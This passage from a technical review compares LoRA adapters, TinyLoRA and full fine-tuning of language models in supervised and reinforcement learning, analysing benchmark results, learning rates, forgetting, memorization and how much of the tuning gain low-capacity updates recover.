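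In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256 on programming and mathematics. They used Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, and put adapters on all its large matrices. They trained it in two ways. Instruction tuning used question-and-answer pairs, about 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of raw code or mathematical web pages.

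For mathematics they tested the models on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, on which they give 14.5% as the untuned model's score. That makes it possible to calculate the share of the gain recovered, using each method's best score at any length of training:

| Training data | Rank 16 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | 58.0% (share 88%) | 62.4% (96%) | 63.4% (98%) | 64.2% |
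| Mathematical web pages | 16.5% (14%) | 17.9% (23%) | 20.3% (39%) | 29.3% |

The rank-16 adapter's two-point gain on web pages is hard to distinguish from noise with 1,319 test problems. Capping the rank at 64 would have barely reduced performance for the question-and-answer data.

Code was harder for LoRA, as measured on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. With instruction tuning, the best full fine-tuning run solved 49.7% and a rank-256 adapter matched it at 49.8%, but after four passes over the data, rank 64 had reached only 41.7% and rank 16 only 35.8%. After training on 20 billion tokens of raw code, full fine-tuning scored 26.3%, rank 256 scored 22.4% and rank 16 scored 16.2%. The rank-256 adapter needed all 20 billion tokens to do about as well as full fine-tuning did after 4 billion.

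In the same paper, rank made much less difference on Tülu-v2-mix, a broad set of instructions and conversations. On a test of conversation quality, adapters of every rank scored within one standard error of full fine-tuning, although that test has only 80 questions. How far a given rank fell short of full fine-tuning therefore varied greatly between datasets, even with the same model and experimenters.

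### Where low ranks leave the curve

Thinking Machines Lab varied rank more finely in the supervised half of its 2025 experiments, from 1 to 512. It trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models for one pass over Tulu3, an instruction-following dataset, and part of OpenThoughts3, which contains worked reasoning. The lab tried a range of learning rates in every condition and measured the loss on the answers' tokens rather than test scores.

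High-rank adapters and full fine-tuning followed nearly the same curve, with loss falling linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. Lower-rank adapters followed this curve at first and then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened. The lab attributes this to the adapter running out of capacity. The low-rank runs still kept improving, but more slowly, so a system with limited capacity may be able to make up some of the shortfall with more training.

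The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. When the lab repeated the comparison on 14 models, it estimated the ratio at 9.8. A study that uses one rate for both methods therefore puts LoRA at a disadvantage. Biderman and colleagues searched over learning rates and recommend a tenfold ratio for instruction tuning. But their appendix lists the same rate for both methods in continued pretraining on code, and a LoRA rate only four times higher in continued pretraining on mathematical web pages. The large gaps in those two experiments may come partly from learning rates that were too low for LoRA.

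The lab also found that large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, a drawback that a parameter count doesn't capture. With batches of 32, the gap between the two methods was small and shrank over time. Both reached their lowest loss with small batches, so developers can mostly avoid the problem.

The choice of matrices mattered more. On Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-256 adapter on the attention matrices did clearly worse than a rank-128 adapter on the feed-forward matrices, although the two were similar in size (about 250 million and 240 million parameters). Adding attention adapters to feed-forward ones gave no further improvement, and Biderman and colleagues had found much the same. These results fit the storage measurements by Tan and colleagues, in which feed-forward adapters held more bits per parameter. A cap of a given size may therefore reduce the gain by more or less, depending on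 which matrices the optimizer can change.

The lab measured only loss in these runs, so its results cannot be used to calculate what share of the gain in test scores low-capacity tuning captures. Loss is an average over every token of the answer, and most tokens are easy to predict whether or not the model has learned the task. Two models with the same loss could still behave differently in a long conversation, where one mistake affects everything after it.

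### Procedures with many branches

Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) report such a case in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*. They wanted models to follow a procedure through a whole conversation, as a customer service agent does. They drew flowcharts for three procedures: booking travel (14 steps), troubleshooting Zoom (14 steps), and handling insurance claims (55 steps). Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote between 1,912 and 6,264 training conversations for each procedure by following paths through its flowchart. The tuned models never saw the flowcharts, so they had to infer the procedures from the conversations.

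The models were Qwen models with 3 billion weights for travel and 8 billion for the other two procedures. Dennis and colleagues tested each tuned model in 200 conversations with a simulated customer. Claude played the customer and then graded each conversation from 1 to 5 on five criteria, one of which was task success. They then had a second model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, grade everything again by the same instructions. The average grades for task success were:

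| Procedure | Judge | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Full fine-tuning | Largest possible share at rank 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | Claude | 2.54 | 2.10 | 4.11 | 35% |
| Travel | GPT-4.1 | 3.64 | 3.10 | 4.32 | 63% |
| Zoom | Claude | 3.99 | 4.14 | 4.50 | 90% |
| Zoom | GPT-4.1 | 4.34 | 4.43 | 4.56 | 96% |
| Insurance | Claude | 1.90 | 2.10 | 4.47 | 32% |
| Insurance | GPT-4.1 | 3.15 | 3.33 | 4.17 | 74% |

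Dennis and colleagues do not report grades for the untuned models, so the true share of the gain is unknown. The last column is based on the assumption that an untuned model would get the lowest possible grade, 1.

Claude scored the rank-128 adapter 2.10 on insurance claims, against 4.47 for full fine-tuning. The adapters did not break down mid-conversation. On travel booking, they brought at least 95% of conversations to an end, but they skipped decisions or left out information that the procedure required. For a help desk, this kind of failure is worse than an obvious breakdown because the conversation would be recorded as finished.

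The size of the gap depends heavily on the judge. On insurance, it is 2.37 points when Claude grades and 0.84 when GPT-4.1 does. Dennis and colleagues explain that Claude marked down contradictory or invented content, while GPT-4.1 mostly checked whether the model had gone through the stages. If so, Claude's grades are closer to what a customer would care about. But Claude also wrote the training conversations, so it may favour the models that best imitate its style. Both judges ranked full fine-tuning above LoRA on every criterion and every procedure, so the gap is probably not just an effect of the judge.

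The learning rate is a more serious problem, because Dennis and colleagues tried only one for LoRA. They used 2 × 10⁻⁴ for LoRA and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning, the tenfold ratio that Thinking Machines Lab found, so they avoided the most common mistake. But LoRA is more sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning. In the learning-rate searches by Biderman and colleagues, no LoRA rate other than the best reached 90% of the best score, whereas full fine-tuning had two or three that did.

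The scaling constant α may have made this worse. Thinking Machines Lab kept α at 32, which makes the first steps of training the same size at every rank. Dennis and colleagues set α to twice the rank. By the lab's reasoning, this makes the first steps grow in proportion to the rank, so the rank-128 adapter would have started with steps eight times as large as the rank-16 adapter's. Biderman and colleagues used the same rule for α and had to halve the learning rate at rank 256 to keep training stable. A learning rate that was too high could explain why the travel grades fell as the rank rose, but it is a less natural explanation for the poor result at rank 16.

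A different learning rate might have produced a better rank-32 travel adapter. Dennis and colleagues argue that no other rate would have helped, because the adapter reached its lowest loss on held-out conversations after three passes over the data and then began to overfit. This shows only that longer training at the same rate would not have helped. It is also unclear which weights they tested. For full fine-tuning, they say they chose the version with the lowest held-out loss, but for the travel adapters they report only that training ran for 20 passes. If they tested the adapters after the last pass, overfitting could account for part of the gap.

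At its best, the rank-32 adapter had a lower loss than full fine-tuning, 0.81 against 0.89, although its task success was far worse. Dennis and colleagues conclude that LoRA learned the surface of the text but failed to track the state of the conversation, citing its rising loss on the last four turns. Yet even on those turns, the adapter's loss stayed below that of full fine-tuning in every pass they list. One possible reason for the mismatch between loss and task success is that loss measures next-token prediction on correct conversations, while a model in use has to continue from its own earlier turns, so its mistakes build up. Whatever the reason, equal loss curves are weak evidence that limiting capacity does little harm in a task of this kind.

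Dennis and colleagues also argue from the weights that no optimizer could have rescued LoRA. Any matrix is a sum of rank-1 pieces, which singular value decomposition finds and orders by size. When they applied it to the weight changes made by full fine-tuning, the 128 largest pieces accounted for only 43% to 51% of the change, measured by the sum of its squared entries. No rank-128 adapter can copy more of the change than that.

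That conclusion doesn't follow, because the calculation only limits how closely an adapter can copy one particular change, and a different low-rank change might do the task just as well. In the toy problem with 1,000 numbers, ordinary training may end anywhere in a 990-dimensional region, and most of those end points are far from the nearest solution inside a given random slice. Biderman and colleagues found high-rank changes in their own fully tuned models, but wrote that this does not rule out low-rank solutions and shows only that full fine-tuning does not usually find them. They also showed that adding a little random noise to a matrix gives a similar spread of pieces, so much of the measured rank may have nothing to do with the task.

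The study gives good reason to expect some loss on branching procedures at ordinary ranks, but only a poor estimate of how much. It also cannot separate the effects of a procedure's complexity from those of the amount of data, because Zoom, where LoRA did best, had more than twice as many training conversations as insurance.

### Equal scores from different changes

LoRA and full fine-tuning may change a model differently even when they perform equally well on a task. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the weights of RoBERTa-Base models that the two methods had tuned to nearly the same accuracy on six classification tasks. It also examined the Llama-2-7B models that Biderman and colleagues had trained.

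Shuttleworth and colleagues applied singular value decomposition to each weight matrix before and after tuning. This splits a matrix into rank-1 pieces, each with a direction (its singular vector) and a size (its singular value). Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the existing large pieces. LoRA added large new pieces whose directions were unlike any in the pretrained matrix, and the researchers call these intruder dimensions. Intruder dimensions became rarer as the adapter's rank rose past a certain point, and a rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics had none among its ten largest pieces.

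The difference affects how much the model forgets, or gets worse at things outside the new task. Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting with three tests of common sense and school science. After 20 billion tokens of code, the fully tuned model averaged 54.5% on them, compared with 61.7% for the rank-256 LoRA adapter and 63.5% for the rank-16 adapter. LoRA may have forgotten less partly because it also learned less, but Shuttleworth and colleagues found that it usually forgot less even when both methods had learned the new task equally well.

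With high learning rates, however, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning, while its accuracy on the new task stayed about the same. Across these runs, the number of intruder dimensions correlated strongly with forgetting (rank correlation 0.97) but had no clear relation to accuracy. To test whether intruder dimensions caused the forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the largest one in each matrix. In a rank-256 adapter trained on mathematics, shrinking these dimensions to 30% of their size removed a third of the forgetting and reduced accuracy by 0.1%. Shrinking neighbouring dimensions that came from pretraining made forgetting worse.

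*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) disputes that forgetting less is an advantage of LoRA. It reports that full fine-tuning also learns less and forgets less at a lower learning rate. In its experiments, some fully tuned model always learned more and forgot less than LoRA, provided that fine-tuning used the same optimizer as pretraining. The result of Biderman and colleagues reappeared when the comparison included only the learning rate that was best for learning the new task. If this holds for larger models, developers could limit forgetting by lowering the learning rate, without capping the number of trainable parameters.

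LoRA usually causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning, but repeated tuning reverses this. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. The model lost earlier skills faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and fastest at the lowest ranks, because each round added more intruder dimensions. Products like the help desk often go through many rounds of tuning. Twelve monthly adapters of rank 8, each merged into the weights, can add up to a change of rank 96. A hard cap would therefore have to apply to the total change from the original system, or developers would have to keep the adapters separate, which Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend for other reasons.

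### When supervised tuning tolerates a cap

The amount of new information in the training data is the best-supported guide to how much of the gain is lost by limiting an adapter's capacity. Thinking Machines Lab's estimate of one bit per token gives a rough upper limit on the information in the data, and an adapter can store roughly two bits per parameter. By these estimates, the 103 million tokens of mathematical questions and answers contain at most about 100 million bits. On a 7-billion-parameter model, Biderman and colleagues found that an ordinary rank-16 adapter, which can hold about 80 million bits, fell somewhat short of full fine-tuning, while a rank-64 adapter, which can hold about 320 million, nearly matched it. The mathematical web pages contain up to 15 billion bits, and a rank-256 adapter, which can hold about 1.3 billion, recovered 39% of the gain.

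A test by Baseten (2025), a company that runs AI models for other firms, fits the same pattern. It trained models to write up medical consultations, with about 1,000 tokens in each answer. Adapters of rank 8 and above kept up with full fine-tuning, but ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind at 30,000 examples. Those examples hold at most 30 million bits. On a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, adapters of rank 1, 4 and 8 can store about 6, 24 and 48 million bits, so the 30 million falls between ranks 4 and 8, where the results split. This close agreement may be luck, since much of a medical note repeats the consultation and gives the adapter little to store.

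The type of task matters as well as the amount of information. By the same estimate, the 73 million tokens of programming questions would just fit into a rank-16 adapter, yet that adapter solved 35.8% of the test problems, against 49.7% for full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues suggest that code differs more from the pretraining data than English word problems do. A lack of capacity cannot explain the failures on travel booking either. Even at 2,000 tokens each, the 1,912 conversations would hold less than 4 million bits, and the rank-16 adapter, with 13 million parameters, could store about 26 million. If LoRA really does worse on such procedures, either training fails to find a good low-rank change or none exists.

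Low-capacity tuning probably captures more of the gain in larger models, but the evidence comes mainly from classification. Intrinsic dimension falls as models grow, which supports setting the cap in absolute terms, such as a fixed number of bits, because the same cap would sacrifice less of the gain in a larger model. Biderman and colleagues left the question open for code and mathematics. Dennis and colleagues used two model sizes, but never on the same procedure.

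All the successes on harder tasks used adapters with millions of parameters. The results with a few hundred parameters come from yes-or-no questions, and supervised training of adapters that small does badly on school mathematics. For the help desk, 5,000 old replies of 200 tokens each contain at most a million bits, so a rank-1 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model should have more than enough capacity to learn their tone and format. Twenty million tokens of documentation for new products could exceed that capacity. If the replies have to follow a long procedure for refunds, the developer would need to test whole conversations before concluding that limiting the adapter's size does little harm to performance.

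## Experiments with reinforcement learning

### Rank 1 against full fine-tuning

On mathematics problems, reinforcement learning works with much smaller adapters than supervised training needs. The best-known evidence is the second half of *LoRA Without Regret*. Thinking Machines Lab trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The reward depended only on the final answer. For each solution that the model wrote, training raised

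Σₜ (p_learner / p_sampler) Adv

where Adv is the solution's advantage over the average attempt and the sum runs over its tokens. The fraction compares each token's probability under the model in training with its probability under the copy that wrote the solution, since the two can differ slightly.

The lab chose Llama because the pretraining data of recent Qwen models includes material that improves their performance at math, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning added. It tried a range of learning rates for every adapter size and for full fine-tuning. On both datasets, a rank-1 adapter reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning and came close to that peak over a wider range of learning rates than full fine-tuning did. The best learning rate for LoRA was again about ten times that for full fine-tuning, and adapters on the attention matrices alone again did worse.

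A larger experiment used Qwen3-8B-Base and DeepMath, a bigger and generally harder collection of problems, with solutions limited to 8,192 tokens. When each used its best learning rate, adapters of different ranks and full fine-tuning had almost the same learning curve. The lab saw the same result on held-out problems from AIME, an American competition exam. With both methods, solutions also grew longer during training, with more backtracking and checking of earlier steps.

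The lab claims a match only to within the noise of reinforcement learning, and it published charts but no table of scores. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so one problem changes the score by 3.3 points. The charts rule out the kind of gap that Biderman and colleagues found in supervised training on code, but readers could miss a loss of two or three points.

Others have repeated the experiment on a smaller scale. Hugging Face followed Thinking Machines Lab's recipe with SmolLM3-3B. Over 500 steps, the average training reward followed the same curve with a rank-1 adapter as with full fine-tuning, though Hugging Face gives no scores on held-out problems. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* also reports that LoRA matches full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning when there is little data.

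*Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 Stanford course project by Gernitis, is the most detailed reproduction. It trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH three times at each rank and tested every run on the same 100 held-out problems. The untuned model solved 37.5%.

| Trained part | Accuracy | Standard deviation over three runs | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 55.0% | 2.2 | 98% |
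| Rank 4 | 46.7% | 7.1 | 52% |
| Rank 16 | 52.7% | 1.9 | 85% |
| Rank 64 | 53.7% | 3.1 | 91% |
| Rank 256 | 54.7% | 4.0 | 97% |
| All weights | 55.3% | 2.9 | 100% |

Gernitis writes that every adapter fell within one standard deviation of full fine-tuning, but the rank 4 adapter did not. Rank 4 has no obvious reason to do worse than rank 1, so the dip is probably noise. But if noise can lower the share of the gain at rank 4 to 52%, the 98% at rank 1 is imprecise too. The runs were also short, at 100 steps with 16 attempts per step, so the rewards supplied at most 1,600 bits, compared with up to 320,000 in the lab's run on MATH.

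The project also tested the lab's explanation that a pass-or-fail reward carries too little information to fill even a small adapter. If that is why rank 1 is enough, a richer reward should require a higher rank. Gernitis replaced the single reward with one for every token, based on the probability a larger model assigned to that token. Rank 1 scored 42.7% and full fine-tuning 42.0%, so the richer reward did not require more capacity. Gernitis concludes that the difficulty of optimization matters more than the amount of information. But the run was short and the total gain was only about five points, so the result could also be explained by training that never came near the adapter's limit.

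### From LoRA-XS to thirteen parameters

A rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model still has about 3 million parameters. Ordinary LoRA cannot go lower, because even at rank 1 it trains a full column and a full row of numbers for every matrix. Morris and colleagues' TinyLoRA gets below this limit in three steps.

The first step comes from an earlier method, LoRA-XS. LoRA-XS takes the r largest pieces from the singular value decomposition of a weight matrix W and uses

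W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ

The columns of V are the input directions of those pieces, the columns of U are their output directions, and Σ holds their sizes. All three come from the pretrained matrix and stay frozen. Training changes only R, a small r × r matrix that determines how strongly each input direction feeds into each output direction. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 2, LoRA trains 16,384 numbers and LoRA-XS trains four. At r = 1, LoRA-XS trains one number per matrix, which makes the largest piece stronger or weaker.

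The second step replaces R with a weighted sum of u random matrices P₁ to P_u, which also stay frozen:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

Now only the weights v₁ to v_u are trainable, so a matrix can have a single trained number whatever the value of r.

The last step lets several matrices share the same v. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven large matrices in each, so one number per matrix makes 196 parameters. Sharing each number among up to 16 matrices reduces this to 13, the number in the paper's title. Each matrix has its own U, Σ, V and random P, so changing a shared number moves every matrix in its group, each in its own fixed direction. Training adjusts only the 13 numbers, which set how far the matrices move.

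TinyLoRA resembles the training along random directions in the intrinsic-dimension experiments, except that it confines each direction to the strongest components of the pretrained matrix. Morris and colleagues used the two strongest components in their main experiments. On a 3-billion-parameter model, using two components worked slightly better than using one, but using more than two made the results worse. They suggest that extra frozen components make the few trained parameters harder to optimize.

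They also tested how best to use a fixed budget. Giving more matrices their own number worked better than giving each group several shared numbers. When matrices had to share, grouping neighbours in depth worked better than grouping matrices with the same function. Storing the numbers at 32 bits gave better results than 16 bits even for the same total number of bytes, so with so few parameters it can be better to have fewer of them and store each more precisely.

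### School mathematics

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K's 7,500 training problems, making three passes with four attempts per problem. For each adapter size, they tried seven learning rates, averaged three runs at each rate and kept the best average. The untuned model solved 76% of the test problems. Tuning one parameter added four points, tuning 13 raised the score to 91%, and tuning 120 raised it to 95%.

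Supervised training did much worse at the same sizes, reaching 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. It worked best with at least a million parameters. But the two methods differed in their training text as well as their feedback. The supervised runs used the given solutions, while the reinforcement learning runs used solutions the model had written itself. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that supervised training on the model's own outputs might behave differently. Without that comparison at these adapter sizes, it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the reward and how much from imitating unfamiliar text.

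Morris and colleagues say that tuning 120 parameters recovered 95% of the gain on GSM8K, which implies that the score without a cap on parameters was about 96%. On that basis, tuning 13 parameters recovered 15 points of the 20-point gain, or 75%.

However, Morris and colleagues give two different GSM8K scores for the untuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 76% in the text and 88.2% in a table of results on harder problems. The 76% could be a slip, since the same table gives 76.0% for the untuned 3-billion-parameter model. A difference in set-up seems more likely, because the smaller model shows a similar gap. In one experiment, a version of it with all layers sharing parameters reached 70% on GSM8K after training, which they describe as an improvement of over ten points. It must therefore have started below 60%, well under the 76.0% in the table.

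The share of the gain recovered depends heavily on the starting score. If the 7-billion-parameter model's true starting score is 88.2%, tuning 13 parameters recovers only 2.8 of the 7.8 points, or 36%, and tuning 120 recovers 87%. The extra 12 points measured from the lower starting score would then reflect a problem that a different prompt or a more lenient way of reading the answer could also fix.

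### Harder problems

Morris and colleagues trained on 8,523 harder problems and tested on six benchmarks. They reported the averages below, and the shares are calculated from those averages.

| Model | Trained parameters | Average score | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0 | 32.7 | – |
| | 16 | 37.1 | 29% |
| | 252 | 45.0 | 80% |
| | 129,024 | 46.9 | 93% |
| | all | 48.0 | 100% |
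| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0 | 40.3 | – |
| | 13 | 50.1 | 66% |
| | 196 | 53.2 | 87% |
| | 100,352 | 54.6 | 96% |
| | all | 55.2 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 0 | 37.2 | – |
| | 196 | 43.7 | 29% |
| | 392 | 52.8 | 70% |
| | 100,352 | 55.0 | 80% |
| | all | 59.5 | 100% |

The paper's main result, that updating 196 parameters recovered 87% of the gain, comes from the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model. In the Math model, which is the same size, updating 196 parameters recovered only 29%. The Math model also had the most to gain, 22.3 points against 14.9 for the Instruct model, and even updating 100,352 parameters missed a fifth of that gain. On AIME, full fine-tuning raised the Math model's score from 13.3% to 40.0%, while no smaller update got beyond 30%. The difference is only three problems, but it is what one would expect if small updates capture the easy part of a gain first.

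The two Instruct models fit the earlier finding that larger models need fewer trained parameters. The smaller model recovered 29% of its gain with 16 trained parameters, and the larger one recovered 66% with 13. Morris and colleagues found the same trend on GSM8K across the Qwen2.5-Instruct family. They suggest that models with a trillion parameters may need only a handful of trained parameters for many tasks, though this is a long extrapolation from models of this size.

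The shares are less certain than they look because the scores for the untuned and fully tuned models come from another paper, on a training recipe called SimpleRL. Morris and colleagues followed that recipe's settings, but they searched over learning rates for the small updates and used the published results for full fine-tuning. A full fine-tuning run with higher scores would lower every share in the table.

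The average also gives each benchmark the same weight, although AIME has 30 problems and AMC, an easier competition, has 40. For the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, these 70 problems account for 55% of the gain from full fine-tuning. One extra AIME problem raises the six-benchmark average by more than half a point and the share of the gain captured by about four percentage points. The difference between 87% and 95% (the share with 392 parameters) could therefore be chance, but the difference between 87% and 29% is too large for that.

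### What so few numbers could be changing

Thirteen numbers are too few to encode a method for solving word problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge and that tuning changes only its style, in particular by making its answers longer. Longer answers leave room for more intermediate steps, which are known to improve a model's mathematics. In their runs, updates with more parameters tended to produce longer responses and earn higher rewards. This is only a correlation, and harder training could cause both the longer responses and the higher rewards.

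The results from Gernitis also suggest that tuning draws out skills the model already has. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved 29.9% of MATH problems with one randomly sampled attempt and 53.5% with four. After training, it solved about 55% with one attempt. The test conditions differed somewhat, but training seems to have mostly taught the model to give on its first attempt the answers it previously needed up to four attempts to find.

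Some of the gain may be even more superficial. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that the untuned base versions of Qwen2.5 did much worse on MATH-500, a 500-problem test drawn from MATH, with the standard chat template than without it. A chat template is the fixed text that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, and base models have not been trained to use it. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B only restored the score the model already had without the template. Training a few parameters may be enough to teach a model to handle a template, but removing the template would recover that part of the gain without any training.

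Wu and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5 had probably learned some of the test problems in pretraining. They gave each model the first 60% of every MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, whose problems are newer than the Qwen models, Qwen reproduced none word for word.

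Memorized answers could explain a strange result that Wu and colleagues replicated. When they replaced the real reward with a coin flip, which contains no information about which answers are right, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved noticeably on MATH-500, but Llama did not. They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, only correct rewards steadily improved the model, and they raised it above what the researchers had taken to be its ceiling. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly destroyed the model's ability.

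If memorization explains TinyLoRA's results, the smallest updates should recover more of the gain on benchmarks that Qwen has memorized. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B completed 21.2% of MATH-500 problems word for word, but only 0.37% of MinervaMath problems. Consistent with this, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 13 trained parameters recovered 74% of the gain on MATH-500 and only 11% on MinervaMath. With 16 trained parameters, the 3-billion-parameter model recovered 64% on MATH-500 and 11% on MinervaMath.

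But with 196 parameters, the larger Instruct model recovered 88% of the gain on MinervaMath, so memorized problems cannot explain all of the gain from tuning a few hundred parameters. The Math model doesn't fit the pattern either, since with the same number it recovered 56% of the gain on MinervaMath and got slightly worse on MATH-500, the benchmark it had memorized best. MinervaMath also differs from MATH-500 in subject and answer style, which could instead explain the low shares recovered with 13 and 16 parameters.

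The Llama models also help test whether memorization explains the gains, since they show little sign of it. Morris and colleagues report that Llama needs about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen to reach the same performance. Llama barely improved on GSM8K with fewer than five trained parameters, but it reached 85% with about 500, which take up only a kilobyte at 16 bits each. Among models with 3 billion weights, tuning 100 parameters brought Llama to 60% and Qwen to 74%. Low-capacity tuning therefore still works on Llama, though less well than on Qwen. Thinking Machines Lab's rank-1 result also came from Llama, so memorization is an unlikely explanation for it.

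The accounts overlap, and each probably explains part of the gain. In all of them, tuning mostly brings out something already in the model. Wu and colleagues' newly generated arithmetic problems would be a much harder test for TinyLoRA. Correct rewards improved the model on those problems, and it had no remembered answers to bring out. Morris and colleagues limit their claim to mathematics and say it may not carry over to science or creative writing.

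### Experiments in which rank mattered

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, argue that the smallest adapters are not enough. They compared more than twelve ways of restricting what training can change, mostly on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model already trained on the written reasoning of a much larger one. They trained with each method on about 17,400 mathematics problems. The table shows the averages they report, the share of the gain calculated from those averages, and the plain mean of the six benchmark scores in their results.

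| Trained part | Reported average | Share of the gain | Mean of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.5 | – | 36.6 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 40.5 | 0% | 34.5 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 42.3 | 41% | 36.3 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 43.9 | 77% | 37.8 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 42.5 | 45% | 36.6 |
| DoRA, rank 32 | 46.6 | 139% | 40.6 |
| All weights | 44.9 | 100% | 38.8 |

Training at rank 1 produced no gain in this study. VeRA, which freezes two random matrices and trains only the numbers that scale them, averaged 40.7. Yin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning needs a minimum amount of trainable capacity. They recommend DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately.

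The evidence for a minimum is weak, because every method used the same learning rate, 10⁻⁵. If the best rate for LoRA is ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, one rate cannot suit both. Yin and colleagues tried other rates for LoRA, but only lower ones. The reported averages do not equal the mean of the six scores listed beside them, and by that mean LoRA at rank 32 gained nothing either. Rank 16 beat rank 32 on both the reported average and the plain mean, which suggests that differences of a point or two are noise. When they moved to a model with 7 billion weights, DoRA's lead over LoRA shrank from 4.1 points to 0.2.

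They also understate the size of the rank-1 adapter. They report that rank 32 trains 1.55% of the parameters and rank 1 trains 0.0015%, about a thousandth as many, but a rank-1 adapter is only 32 times smaller than a rank-32 one. With adapters on all the large matrices of this model, rank 1 trains about 1.15 million parameters, thousands of times as many as in TinyLoRA's successful updates.

The two sets of results may differ because of the starting model. Training on written reasoning had already taught the distilled model to produce long solutions in the right format, which was the easy part of the gain. Only 4.4 points were left to gain, compared with 14.9 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the TinyLoRA experiments. If small updates are good at bringing out longer and better-formatted answers, they should add little to such a model.

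*RL Learning with LoRA*, by a developer who writes as kalomaze, gives this idea some support. It compares ranks 1, 4, 16 and 64 on three tasks. In the first, a 4-billion-parameter model had to keep a list of names in alphabetical order as the user added more over several turns of conversation. Training at rank 1 worked almost as well as full fine-tuning. In the second, the same model had to put shuffled sentences back into a sensible order, and after 100 steps ranks 1 and 4 were clearly behind. The third task was mathematics, using a distilled 7-billion-parameter model from the same family that Yin and colleagues used, and the gaps between ranks widened as training went on.

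The low ranks may have been learning more slowly. Kalomaze notes that even rank 1 was still improving on the sentence task. The scaling of the adapters could also explain some of the gap. Kalomaze divided α by √r, whereas standard LoRA divides it by r. By Thinking Machines Lab's reasoning, this makes the first training steps grow with the square root of the rank, so rank 64's first steps would have been eight times as large as rank 1's. The gaps might be smaller if the learning rate were tuned separately for each rank.

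The name-sorting task is the closest of these experiments to an agent's work, but it is a short conversation with a simple rule. All the scores in these comparisons come from models with at most 8 billion weights and tasks that end after one answer or a few turns. An agent that uses tools for hours may have to learn many separate skills from its rewards, like the general assistant in Khan's argument, and results on single-answer math problems are weak evidence of how much capacity that would take.

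### Sparse changes and rank collapse

Full fine-tuning by reinforcement learning can also leave most of a model's weights unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after this training. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed, counting any difference of up to 0.00001 as no change. The figure for DeepSeek-R1-Zero was 86%. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged.

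They then retrained the starting model, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. This produced almost the same model. In one experiment, 90.5% of the weights matched the original run to within 0.00001, and all of them matched to within 0.0001. The restricted run solved 72.2% of MATH-500, compared with 69.8% for the original. The sets of weights changed in two runs with different random seeds also overlapped by about 60%, compared with 37% expected by chance.

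Mukherjee and colleagues think the main reason is that the model trains on text close to what it would write anyway, so its weights need only small changes. Their experiments did not support the more obvious explanation, that the usual penalties for moving away from the starting model keep the weights in place.

A sparse change can still take many bits to describe. If 20% of the weights in an 8-billion-parameter model change, with no pattern to which ones, just listing them takes about 5.8 billion bits. The list is also known only after a full training run, so it cannot be used to limit the change from the start.

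The changes were not low-rank either. On average, each matrix's update had more than 99% of the highest possible rank. This is compatible with the success of rank-1 adapters, because rank counts every piece of a change, however small, and a few changed weights scattered over each row are usually enough to give a matrix full rank. As with the customer-service procedures of Dennis and colleagues, the change that full fine-tuning makes does not show whether a smaller one would have done the same job.

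Yin and colleagues tested PiSSA, a method that begins training from the largest pieces of each pretrained matrix, and its average score collapsed to 0.2. They argue that reinforcement learning naturally avoids those pieces, so a method that forces changes there will fail. But LoRA-XS and TinyLoRA, which they did not test, are confined to the same pieces and work. PiSSA may have failed more because of the learning rate or the way it starts training than because of where it makes changes.

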